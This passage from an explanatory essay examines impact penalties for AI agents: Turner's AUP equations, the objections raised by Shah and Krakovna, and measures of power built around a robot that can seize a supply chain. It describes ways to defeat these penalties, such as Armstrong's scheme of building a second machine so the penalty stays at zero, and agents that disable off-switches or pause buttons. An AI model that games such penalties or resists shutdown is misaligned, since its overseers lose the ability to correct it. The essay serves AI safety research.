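This explains only part of AUP. The reward above increases as the agent becomes more able to achieve the possible goals, whereas AUP penalizes gains in that ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues rewrite the formula to include a comparison with inaction, but the comparison doesn't affect the best plan, because what would have happened without the agent doesn't depend on the agent's choices. They acknowledge that they have not derived AUP or any other existing penalty as the solution.

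The setup also assumes that the agent cannot influence when the person speaks. Turner and colleagues caution that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it, or move out of their reach. The setup further assumes that the person is always right. If they confirm the task reward by mistake, the supply-chain robot takes over on its next move.

To see whether AUP at least does well by this standard, Turner and colleagues trained it in Options and Damage and assumed the agent learned its true goal at step 10. They scored it on 1,000 random goals and compared it with an agent without a penalty. AUP scored higher on 78% of the goals in Options but on only 49% in Damage, where the median difference was slightly negative. The researchers didn't know why the results differed between the two levels. In both levels, AUP did far better when the true goal included a penalty for the side effect,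 and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite.

### A good proxy

The main objection to AUP is that its auxiliary values are only a proxy for the agent's influence on the world. They measure how well the agent itself could pursue certain goals. An agent that can restrict its own future options may be able to keep these values constant while its real influence grows, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way to do so.

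Shah accepted the objection but still liked AUP, mainly because of its auxiliary rewards. He thought they gave a good proxy for power, even if the agent has perfect beliefs, and that the proxy would differ from people's intuitive idea of power only in very strange circumstances or when something was optimizing against it. The ambitious hope for impact penalties was about agents capable of that kind of optimization, and he did not consider AUP safe for such agents.

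## Measuring against less informed beliefs

Shah's second way around his argument needs no auxiliary goals. The agent compares what it believes with a "dumber" belief that leaves out part of what it knows. For example, it could calculate how much reward it would collect if it did nothing, or acted at random, for N steps and then played optimally. Shah admitted that the idea was fuzzy. It does avoid a penalty of zero, because an agent's true forecast can stay constant and still differ from the dumber one at every step.

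### The price of waiting

In state S of the supply-chain world, doing nothing earns nothing and changes nothing. N steps of inaction therefore delay the takeover by N steps and multiply its value by 0.9ᴺ. The gap between the two forecasts is

27 − 0.9ᴺ × 27 = 27(1 − 0.9ᴺ)

This is 2.7 for N = 1 and 17.6 for N = 10. Krakovna's formula also gave 2.7 with the robot's own values.

As long as waiting is harmless and earns no reward, the gap is a fixed share of the value of the robot's best plan, whether or not that plan is a takeover. The share is 10% for N = 1 and 65% for N = 10. An honest job that earns more reward than the takeover therefore produces a larger gap.

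| The robot's best plan | Value | Gap for N = 1 | Gap for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work at 1 per step, with no takeover possible | 10 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Takeover | 27 | 2.7 | 17.6 |
| Honest work at 3 per step, with no takeover possible | 30 | 3 | 19.5 |

Shah objected that this method makes no use of the AI's understanding of its environment. The robot can distinguish seizing a supply chain from stacking boxes, but the gap depends only on how much reward it would lose by waiting. Shah expected the results to vary greatly between environments.

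Small changes to the example support his point. If the chance to seize the supply chain disappears after three steps, the robot can only do honest work after ten steps of inaction. The dumber forecast drops to 0.9¹⁰ × 10 = 3.5 and the gap rises to 23.5, although the takeover is no more harmful than before. With random actions instead of inaction, the gap for N = 10 is only 9.7. There is a 98% chance that a robot picking among its three options at random will seize the supply chain by accident within ten steps, so the baseline already includes most of the effect the penalty should detect.

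### Why Turner dropped the auxiliary goals

Turner arrived at a one-step version of this comparison while trying to adapt AUP to superhuman agents. He started with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. He thought this was a pretty good proxy for power, because an agent that hoards resources, disables its off-switch or takes over the world becomes better at staying on. He also thought that a comparison with a one-week horizon would penalize all the classic catastrophes without any information about human values.

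A clever enough agent could still get around the penalty. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour. Whenever the agent tries to maximise its survival, the machine limits its chances to what they were originally. The agent's measured ability to survive stays the same while the agent becomes far more able to pursue its real goal.

Turner's remedy was to replace the auxiliary reward with the primary reward R, because an agent can't become more able to pursue R while its ability to pursue R stays the same.

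He thought this would prevent disasters because of the catastrophic convergence conjecture. According to the conjecture, unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because they give an agent incentives to seek power. If so, an agent that doesn't want power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. And since agents seek power to achieve their own goals, the designer should penalize the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal.

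The conjecture describes a tendency, and Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* allows for exceptions. A goal that an agent achieves best by doing nothing may be unaligned, but it is harmless. A goal of hurting people is catastrophic even without power-seeking. Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most published examples of AI systems exploiting badly specified objectives are benign. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) questions how much the formal theorems about power-seeking establish.

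Turner also considered whether the agent, which maximises the penalized reward rather than R itself, could become much better at earning the penalized reward without becoming better at earning R. He argued that this improvement is limited because the penalty only ever subtracts. The agent's best total for the penalized reward can never exceed its best total for R, so a limit on the best total for R also limits the best penalized total. He noted that the best penalized total can still rise until it equals the best total for R.

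### Four versions of the penalty

Turner numbered his formulas, and equation 1 was the original AUP formula. In equation 2, the primary reward replaces the auxiliary one, so the penalty is

λ · |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

For the supply-chain robot, the penalty for seizing is 2.7λ / 24.3, or 0.11λ. The penalty for working is λ / 24.3, or 0.04λ, because working earns 1 more than doing nothing. Acting in C carries a penalty of 0.11λ at every step. After all these penalties are subtracted, a takeover is worth 27(1 − λ/24.3) and a lifetime of work is worth 10(1 − λ/24.3). The robot therefore takes over if λ is below 24.3 and does nothing if λ is above it, so no value of λ makes it prefer work.

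Turner saw the cause of this problem. Q* includes the immediate reward, so the agent pays for every bit of reward it earns, whether or not it gains any power. Equation 3 leaves the immediate reward out and compares only the values of the next states:

λ · |E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)]| / Q*(s,∅)

Here s′ is the state after the action and s″ is the state after the no-op. Work now has no penalty, because it leaves the robot in S just as the no-op does. The penalty for seizing is 3λ / 24.3, or 0.12λ. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this version is safe only if it is safe for the agent to collect as much reward as it can on the current step, since nothing now discourages that.

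Equation 4 changes the denominator to V*(s) − Q*(s,∅), the value the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. Turner made this change because the old denominator grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty when it matters most, and because even large gains in power may barely change a very capable agent's prospects. Turner thought that locking a superintelligence in a box would hardly lower the value of its best plan, because it would expect to get out. The raw difference is also close to zero when the agent could still disable its off-switch one step later. Dividing by the small loss from waiting keeps the penalty from vanishing.

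Equation 5 replaces the absolute value with max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0), so only increases are penalized. Many modest plans reduce the agent's ability to pursue R, and Turner saw no reason to discourage them. In the example of the robot by the door, the robot's value falls from 10 to 0 when it goes through and collects its reward. The penalty for that move is 10λ / (10 − 9), or 10λ, under equation 4 and zero under equation 5.

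| Equation | Cost of seizing the supply chain | Cost of a step of work | Cost of going through the door | λ above which the first robot works honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11λ | 0.04λ | 0.11λ | none |
| 3 | 0.12λ | 0 | 1.11λ | 138 |
| 4 | 1.11λ | 0 | 10λ | 15.3 |
| 5 | 1.11λ | 0 | 0 | 15.3 |

A reader complained that many of these choices were ad hoc. Turner replied that all of them followed from the idea behind AUP except the denominator, which he had chosen by considering what kind of rescaling would keep making sense and be hard to game.

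### A penalty that ignores the stakes

The denominator has a surprising consequence. Suppose that the immediate reward depends on the state but not on the action. Then the Bellman equation gives

V*(s) = R(s) + γE[V*(s′)]
Q*(s,∅) = R(s) + γE[V*(s″)]

where s′ is now the state after the optimal action. The difference between the two lines is γ(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)]). This is the denominator of equation 5, and it is exactly γ times the numerator. Whenever the optimal action is better than the no-op, its penalty is therefore λ/γ.

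Seizing the supply chain and doing nothing both earn 0 on the first step, so the result applies in S. The penalty is 3λ / 2.7, or 1.11λ. If C gave a reward of 30 a step instead of 3, the penalty would be 30λ / 27, which is still 1.11λ. But the takeover would be worth 270, so λ would have to exceed 234 instead of 15.3 to keep the robot at work.

When the other robot is two moves from the door, its next step across the room also incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, the same as for seizing a supply chain. Walking leads to a state worth 10 and idling to a state worth 9, a difference of 1. Waiting loses 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, and dividing 1 by 0.9 gives 1.11.

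Turner remarked that the penalty is generally at most λ. With the discount factor of 0.996 from his earlier experiments, λ/γ is 1.004λ, so he was nearly right for this case. The penalty can exceed λ by more when the best action sacrifices reward now for more later. If the supply-chain robot's no-op let its honest work continue and earned 1, the robot would lose only 27 − 25.3 = 1.7 by waiting, and the penalty for seizing would be 3λ / 1.7, or 1.76λ.

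The penalty for a suboptimal action depends on how it compares with the best one. An action that achieves a tenth of the best available increase receives a tenth of the penalty. A reader objected that an agent could exploit this by arranging for one action to be extraordinarily good at a particular moment, so that other actions that greatly increase its power would then receive only a small penalty. The reader imagined an agent giving up distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way. Turner answered that designers could keep rewards between 0 and 1, and that reasonable plans would probably earn a fair share of the maximum, which would limit the exploit.

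Equation 5 does succeed in the supply-chain example. It penalises seizing but not working, so a large enough λ produces the behaviour the designer wants. Working incurs no penalty because it leaves the robot's best plan, the takeover, exactly as good as before.

### Shah's calculation

In a separate comment, Shah analysed equation 5 for deterministic worlds in which reward depends only on the state. He considered an agent that follows the optimal policy for R and always has a better option than doing nothing. Each step brings a penalty of λ/γ, and he concluded that the total is infinite. The agent would then prefer to do nothing forever, whether or not the optimal policy gains any power.

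His sum leaves out the discounting of later penalties. With discounting, the total is finite:

(λ/γ)(1 + γ + γ² + ⋯) = λ / (γ(1 − γ))

This is about 11.1λ when γ is 0.9. Shah's conclusion still mostly holds after the correction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy earns at most 1 / (1 − γ) = 10 in total, so any λ above 0.9 makes it worse than doing nothing. Below that, whether it is worse depends on the task.

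Because the denominator was responsible for this result, Shah also tried a version with constant scaling. He assumed that the no-op leaves the world exactly as it is, and that the agent never takes an action that is worse than the no-op. The penalty at each step is then λ(V*(s′) − V*(s)). This closely resembles the signed penalty λ(γV*(s′) − V*(s)), which cancels out over time, but the first term lacks its γ. Most of the sum still cancels. What remains, apart from a constant, is a charge of

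k · V*(s), with k = λ(1 − γ)/γ

for every state that the agent enters. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from reaching good states, in proportion to how good they are for R. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the opposite error, a reward with some of V* mixed in, which can make an agent stay at a stepping stone forever instead of going on to its goal.

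Shah thought this had little to do with measuring impact and was closer in spirit to satisficing and quantilization. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches some threshold. A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of a base distribution of plans, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If the distribution consists of human managers' plans and one in 1,000 involves seizing a supply chain, a quantilizer that draws from the best 10% will choose such a plan at most 1% of the time.

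Both methods limit how hard an agent pursues its goal without measuring its effects on the world. Both have obvious weaknesses. A satisficer with a threshold of 9, for example, would accept honest work, worth 10, but would also accept the takeover. Shah argued that anyone who wants this kind of restraint should use one of these methods directly, because they are simpler and easier to understand. He said that AUP without the auxiliary goals amounted to telling an agent to optimise for R but not for long-term R.

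### The off-switch test

Turner tested equation 5 in one small world, Correction, where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. The agent disables the switch and finishes the level for any λ up to 1 under the one-step version of the original formula, but only for λ up to 0.125 under equation 5. The new penalty therefore prevents resistance over a wider range of λ.

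Under the original formula, the only sizeable penalty is about λ, for ending the level, against a reward of 1. Equation 5 instead penalizes the agent for following the optimal policy on the way to the goal, and not for reaching it. If each move along the way adds a penalty of about λ, a limit of one eighth would fit a path of about eight such moves.

On that reading, the result is less encouraging than it looks. An agent that lets itself be switched off after two steps can't complete a path of that length, so in this level it can't both accept correction and do its job. The test can't distinguish an agent that avoids gaining power from one that avoids anything requiring several steps of planning. Turner left open whether equation 5 would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

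### Krakovna's objections

Krakovna was surprised and disappointed that the sequence ended with this version of AUP. Random auxiliary goals have some chance of covering the outcomes that people care about. The agent's reward is a poor substitute for them, because nobody would need an impact penalty if that reward matched what people want.

Shah spelled out a version of this argument. To prevent a catastrophe, the designer has to protect people's ability to pursue their goals, but equation 5 limits the agent's ability to pursue a different goal. Limiting the agent's ability might still protect people's if both depend on how much power the agent has. But Shah didn't believe that the penalty would keep the agent's power low, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

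In the supply-chain example, the penalty for the takeover is 1.11λ whether the people who depend on the supply chain lose 9, lose 9,000 or don't exist. Krakovna concluded that the method can't prevent side effects even in principle. She expected it to do badly in SafeLife, where an agent could wipe out every green pattern without becoming any better at its own task.

She also suspected that a penalty built from the task reward would directly oppose that reward. Depending on λ, the agent would either pursue its reward as usual or do nothing useful. Equation 2 has exactly this effect on the supply-chain robot. Equation 5 lets the robot work, but only because its work needs no preparation.

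Suppose that reading a manual takes one step, which earns no reward. Afterwards, the reward per step rises from 1 to 2 for honest work and from 3 to 3.3 for a takeover. Reading the manual raises the value of the robot's best plan from 27 to 29.7, so the penalty for reading it is 2.7λ / 2.7 = λ. Reading it and then working honestly is worth 0.9 × 20 − λ = 18 − λ, which is better than working honestly without it only if λ is below 8. But λ has to be above 15.3 to prevent a takeover, so no single λ makes the robot read the manual and then work honestly.

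This matters for the guarantee Turner hoped to offer. He proposed starting with a very large λ and lowering it slowly until the agent did something reasonably helpful. That would avoid catastrophe if catastrophic plans incurred, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful plan designers would want. Here the penalty for the takeover is 1.11 times the penalty for reading a manual. One of Turner's readers had a similar worry, that if an AI asked to invent a better solar cell began with a materials science textbook, learning the subject might count as a forbidden gain in ability.

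Krakovna's strongest example is a virus laboratory. An AI is rewarded for designing new viruses and carelessly lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most life on Earth, but it doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses. Equation 5 would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

The example also counts against the conjecture. Krakovna pointed out that the other disasters people worry about, such as accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, don't depend on anyone taking over the world. If the world is that fragile, a very capable AI could trigger a disaster without seeking power, so she was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main route to catastrophe.

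Turner agreed that equation 5 would do badly in SafeLife but thought it was the wrong test. He was trying to design an agent that could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. An agent that capable might avoid breaking vases anyway, because it would predict that breaking them would get it into trouble with the people who still had power over it. He argued that if designers can't prevent power-seeking, they can't prevent both power-seeking and small side effects. He also reminded Krakovna that such agents could get around random auxiliary goals.

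He accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that the equations did not work as well as he had hoped. He called the approach "wildly inappropriate" for problems such as SafeLife, and told another reader that he did not consider equation 5 safe for a very advanced AI. He still thought that the equations closed certain loopholes and exposed the main difficulties in penalizing power-seeking, and he remained slightly more optimistic than his critics about using the agent's own reward for superintelligent systems.

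Krakovna suggested an experiment that could help settle the matter. Unlike Correction, its environment would offer three kinds of behaviour: putting a strawberry on a plate, doing so while also taking over the world, and doing nothing. A good penalty would make the agent choose the first for some range of λ, instead of switching straight from the takeover to inaction.

Krakovna also doubted that a penalty could do without information about human values, the hope that first attracted Turner to AUP. On AXRP (2021), Filan asked her what separates a trivial change in the weather from a hurricane steered into a major city, apart from people caring much more about the hurricane. She told him that a measure that uses no information about human values probably can't also be useful in the way people want, and credited Shah with the point.

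### An agent that ties its own hands

Stuart Armstrong found a loophole in the one-step comparison. The penalty is zero whenever acting and doing nothing leave the agent equally able to pursue R, and the agent can arrange this.

In his example, the agent spends N steps building a second machine that will maximise R without any penalty. It programs the machine to start maximising R immediately if the machine is ready one step late, but to restrain the agent for one step first if it is ready on time. R-maximising begins at the same moment in both cases, so the agent loses nothing by pausing during construction. Continuing to build incurs no penalty, because it never improves on a pause. Once the machine is running, it can keep the agent so restricted that every action has the same result as the no-op. The penalty then stays at zero, however much power the machine gains.

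The trick can work without the second machine. Armstrong argued more generally that V* assumes the agent will be free to act optimally later, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change V* at will. Turner largely agreed. He had said that a randomly chosen action would work as well as the no-op, and a reader asked whether this would prevent the trick. It might not, because the agent could arrange for most of its possible actions to activate the second machine.

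Turner didn't think this problem was fatal to AUP. He said most of the problems that people had claimed would doom it had turned out to be fixable design choices. Armstrong replied that whenever people had claimed to have an impact measure that worked, he had found a way to break it.

### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier proposed a baseline that leaves out much less of what an AI knows. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), they compare the world as it will be with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The AI predicts both worlds using its full understanding of how things work. Its foresight doesn't reduce the difference to zero, because only one prediction includes the AI's own actions.

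If the comparison used only the supply-chain robot's own reward, the baseline would be the limit of the N-step baseline as N grows. The robot would get no reward in that baseline, so the gap would be the full 27, but it still wouldn't measure harm. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare facts about the world, which detects the harm in Krakovna's laboratory. The world with the AI has a pandemic and the world without it doesn't, whereas an AI that reads a textbook leaves the two worlds almost the same.

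However, someone has to decide which facts to compare. Any working machine moves countless air molecules, so the descriptions have to be coarse enough to ignore such changes and detailed enough to include what matters. Useful work changes the world too, and curing a disease makes it very different from a world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore also look for ways to allow the intended effect. Without such exceptions, an AI that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt has the same reason to put it back on the belt as an agent under Krakovna's initial inaction baseline.

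## Whether an agent that foresees everything can gain power

Turner distinguished conceptual AUP, the idea that an agent should pursue its goal without gaining power, from his equations, including the penalty built on the agent's own reward. He expected a paperclip-making agent that followed this idea to "narrowly improve paperclip production efficiency" rather than build lots of factories, copy itself or sit idle. The agent would look only at its own abilities, so it wouldn't have to work out its effects on distant stars or whether turning north in a maze would somehow cause a tornado.

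Shah's argument casts doubt on this idea as well as the equations. If an agent has foreseen everything it will ever do, it's unclear when it could gain power.

### Power as other people see it

Turner replied that conceptual AUP penalizes gains in power as people intuitively perceive them, not as his formal definition measures them. People who watched the robot seize the supply chain would say that it had gained power, even if the world were secretly deterministic.

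Shah answered that an optimal agent with perfect beliefs would never say, even intuitively, that its power had changed. He asked for an example of an action such an agent could take to change its power. If "intuitive" meant from the perspective of real people, he thought AI alignment had plenty of other conceptual solutions, such as "do what I mean" or "promote human flourishing".

Turner then suggested that people perceive someone's power as depending on the easily exploitable opportunities in their situation, meaning those that a roughly human-level mind could notice and use. Gaining a lot of money increases power in this sense, even if the owner is an optimal agent. So does gaining control of the supply chain, because an ordinary manager in the robot's place may have no idea how to take control in S but could stop every shipment tomorrow in C.

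The robot's foresight is irrelevant under this definition, because the definition doesn't depend on what the robot expected. Turner admitted that the definition has strange edge cases. For example, a collection of passwords and contracts that only a superhuman planner could combine into a takeover would hardly count as power, so the robot could gather them without a penalty. The robot would still incur a penalty on reaching C, unless it held its new power in a form that no ordinary mind could use.

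Turner also pointed out that this solution doesn't involve human values in particular. Shah thought the same was true of "be nice", "follow norms", "be corrigible" and "be obedient". All of these require the AI to know something about people, but so does penalizing power.

Turner meant conceptual AUP to make the problem easier to think about. One can first ask whether a robust penalty on perceived gains in power would prevent catastrophe, and look for a formula later. Shah replied that one could equally ask whether a robust reward for actions that people perceive as nice would prevent it. The main difference he saw was that there is more hope of defining power than niceness without reference to people. But such a definition of power is open to his original objection.

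This is a difficulty for Turner because human-level opportunities make the robot's gain visible but bring back the dependence on people that a formal account of power was supposed to remove. After the two continued the discussion privately, Turner clarified that he had been arguing only that conceptual AUP is correct, and that this should make people only mildly more optimistic about implementing it for superintelligent systems. Shah had little reason to dispute that, since he had said elsewhere that keeping an AI's power low would probably work.

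### Making paperclips without becoming better at it

Shah objected more strongly to another wording of the idea, that an agent should optimize its objective without becoming more able to optimize it. He said he didn't know what this meant. Optimizing for paperclips means acting over time so that there are as many as possible, and becoming more able to do so means acting now so that there can be more later. The only difference he could find between the two was in actions that bring immediate reward, so the instruction seemed to mean "be greedy", which would make an AI useless for most tasks.

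Turner answered with a factory. An owner can tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, and add that the manager will lose the job if production capacity goes up or the machines get upgraded. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner then compared three plans:

- Make 10 paperclips a day.
- Make 10 paperclips a day, but also take over the planet and control a conglomerate that could make millions a day and never does.
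- Take over the planet and make millions of paperclips a day.

The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips, but only the second gives the agent the ability to produce millions. So having an ability differs from using it, and the owner's instruction is more than a demand for greed.

Shah thought the instruction made sense only because Turner had named two specific things the manager must not do. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy a new factory, force people to work longer hours, or spread propaganda that persuades others to hand over their paperclips. He also asked what happens if the manager finds that a different source of steel reduces the defect rate. Shah said he was uncertain about the concept itself as well as how to program it.

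The repair shows that the instruction needs a baseline. If a factory that makes 100 paperclips a day loses a machine and drops to 80, repairing the machine adds 20 a day compared with output just before the repair, but nothing compared with output before the breakdown. Better steel poses a different problem. If it reduces defects from 5% to 2%, the same machines make about 3% more good paperclips. The owner might call this an increase in capacity, but it is also the kind of narrow efficiency improvement that Turner wanted from his paperclip agent.

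One could reply that a limit on the size of the gain would be enough, because a 3% improvement is so far from taking over the planet that the unclear cases in between hardly matter. This works for paperclips because the factory can already make them. Shah's other example was an agent that has to cure cancer. It can't do so yet, so it must first become much more capable, and a limit that allows this might also allow it to gain a great deal of power. Turner said these were good questions but still felt that the idea had some merit. He said he would either write about it more fully or explain why he had come to agree with Shah.

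### Power that the agent already had

In another exchange, Turner himself questioned what people are comparing an agent's power with when they think it is gaining power. In a sense the agent always had that power, and observers only come to realize it. Similarly, someone who has known the combination to a safe for years could have opened it on any day, but her neighbours think she has suddenly become rich when she finally does.

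The robot is in the same position in S. Its best plan already includes the takeover, so the takeover only shows observers what the robot could do all along. A formula for their impression would therefore depend on how much they knew about the robot, as a penalty based on people's expectations would.

This made Turner more pessimistic about finding a clean formalization of "don't gain power". He still believed that the formal definition of power was correct, but he suspected that people use a heuristic, possibly a clumsy one, when they think about somebody else gaining power. Shah agreed.

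### Averaging over many goals

The formal definition comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Turner wrote with Shah and three others. On AXRP, Turner said he wrote it to understand why the ability to do one thing so often goes with the ability to do another. The definition starts from attainable utility, averaged over many possible goals R:

average attainable utility of s = E[V_R*(s)]

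Shah had said on a podcast that this formalization was pretty good, but that the power of an agent with extremely good beliefs would never change. He corrected himself after Krakovna pointed out a problem with this claim. If power is an average over many goals, even an agent with perfect beliefs can lose power by taking an irreversible action. Impact does stay constant, because its definition refers to the agent's actual goal. Shah added that power also stays constant under some proposals, which define it by that goal alone.

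To see the difference, suppose two goals are equally likely in the supply-chain example. The first is the earlier auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in S. The second gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in C. From S, an agent with the second goal seizes the supply chain and collects 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| State | Value for the goal of being in S | Value for the goal of being in C | Average | Value for the robot's own goal |
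|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 27 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

The seizure lowers the average by 4.5, even though the robot foresaw it perfectly. The average falls because it includes a goal that the robot doesn't have and can no longer achieve. The value of the robot's own goal rises by 3 over the same move, but only because its income in C is one step closer.

So a formal measure of power can change for an agent that foresees everything. But in this case the measure falls when the robot takes over, while an observer would say the robot had gained power.

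One reason is that C offers so few options. Suppose the robot can put a captured supply chain to k uses. Seizing it starts the first use, and the robot can switch to any other in one move. There is one goal for each use and one for staying in S, all equally likely. With three uses, the average is 8.8 in S and 7 after the seizure, so the robot still loses power. With 20 uses, the average rises from 8.2 to 8.6. The seizure counts as a gain only if there are more than 11 uses.

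Even then the gain is small. An agent with any goal can move from S to C, so its value in S is at least 0.9 times its value in C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 10, so one move in a deterministic world can raise average attainable utility by at most 1 but lower it by as much as 10. The measure is good at detecting lost options, but it rates an agent one step from controlling everything as almost as powerful as one that already does, which is the doubt Turner raised.

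Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that average optimal value has a few problems as a measure of power. It uses a modified version called POWER, which leaves out the reward for the current state, since the agent can't control where it starts, and rescales the rest:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V_R*(s) − R(s)]

With the original two goals, this gives 1 in S and 0.5 in C. The modification makes the numbers easier to compare, but the seizure still counts as a loss.

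The result also depends on how the goals are weighted. If the goal of being in C had a weight of 95% instead of 50%, average attainable utility would rise from 9.05 to 9.5 when the robot took over. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that this problem is general. He represents an agent's choices as a decision tree and allows any ranking of the final outcomes. He proves that we can't rank every set of options by power without substantive information about the agent's goals. A designer can always get a ranking by averaging over goals, but must choose how much each goal counts. Tarsney thinks that power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is also the case that worries designers most.

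A high score also doesn't imply bad intentions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that seeking power in this sense is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. Turner accepted a related drawback of conceptual AUP, which is that it would also restrain a well-meaning agent that needed power to stop a dangerous one.

### Measuring power for limited planners

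The average fully counts a takeover for the robot in S because it assumes perfect planning for every goal. Turner's phrase "easily exploitable opportunities" suggests assuming a less capable planner instead. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines "suboptimal POWER" in an appendix, so the formal approach can accommodate such a planner.

Suppose that an ordinary planner trying to seize the supply chain with three uses has only a 2% chance of succeeding at each step. If an attempt fails, the planner stays in S and can try again.

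| Who is planning | Average in S | Average after the seizure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner | 8.8 | 7 | −1.8 |
| An ordinary planner | 3.6 | 7 | +3.4 |

For the ordinary planner, control of the supply chain nearly doubles the average. This matches what an observer would say, and it doesn't depend on what the robot foresaw. The result supports Turner's claim that one can formalize what people ordinarily mean by gaining power. But the designer has to supply the 2%, and that takes a model of what a human-level mind can do in each situation. This is the knowledge about people that Shah said the penalty would require.

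Some recent measures allow for limited ability, though those described here were not designed to penalise an AI for gaining power. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much an agent's present action reveals about its later state. They use the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour, so plans a model can't find don't raise its score. In small text-based worlds, their estimates agreed closely with direct calculation. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored low, and one that could push the boxes aside scored much higher.

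This doesn't solve the problem for the supply-chain robot. The robot has one goal and always takes the same action in a given state, so anyone who knows its state and policy learns nothing more from seeing it act. Its score is therefore zero at every step, before and after the takeover. The agents in Song and colleagues' test worlds get randomly chosen goals, so their actions vary. The measure also reflects the agent's own limits, so it doesn't include an ordinary planner to compare with an agent that has no limits.

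Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure the power of people instead. They count roughly how many goals a person could reach, given her information, her habits, her mistakes and what others do. With the exponent they prefer, a person's power in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s,g)²

The sum runs over possible goals g, and V(s,g) is the probability that she would reach g if she wanted it. Squaring V gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

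More options can reduce a person's power, because she makes more mistakes when choosing among them. Heitzig and Potham describe her accuracy with a number β and find that her power is greatest with about e^β − 1 options. For β = 2, this is about six options, which give her 1.1 bits of power, while a hundred would give her −1.1 bits.

The measure would detect a takeover, but not necessarily at the moment it happens. Suppose people can direct the supply chain to any of four uses on the next step if the robot leaves it alone, which gives them 2 bits of power. If the robot is about to seize the supply chain and allow only one use, they have 0 bits while the robot is still in S, because Heitzig and Potham calculate V from what the robot will actually do. Their power then stays at 0 when the seizure happens, so a penalty on falls in this measure could miss the takeover for the reason Shah gave.

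Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem because their robot tries to keep people's power high over time, rather than to minimize changes. It compares a future in which people have 2 bits of power with one in which they have 0, and perfect foresight only makes the comparison more accurate. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mentions using the measure instead as a constraint that people's long-term power must not fall while the robot pursues some other objective. That version could have the same problem, because if the robot had planned a takeover from the start, people's long-term power would already be measured as low and might never fall further.

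This is a good answer to the worry that if a perfectly informed robot is about to disempower people, nothing can affect them. But it doesn't show that an agent with perfect foresight can gain power, because it leaves the AI's own power out of the objective. The later paper warns that its robot might acquire more power than the people it helps. For example, the robot might do research and share all its findings, including some that only it can understand. According to the paper, it is debatable whether this is a problem if people also become more powerful.

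The method also requires a model of how people behave, though not of what they currently want, so it has no obvious advantage over "be corrigible" on Shah's test. It also doesn't always produce corrigible behaviour. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to leave a pause button working in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If the robot considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too.

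The evidence that such a robot would behave well is still slight. In a small gridworld, a locked door stood between a person and a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the method, and for tests with real people in large environments where mistakes would matter.
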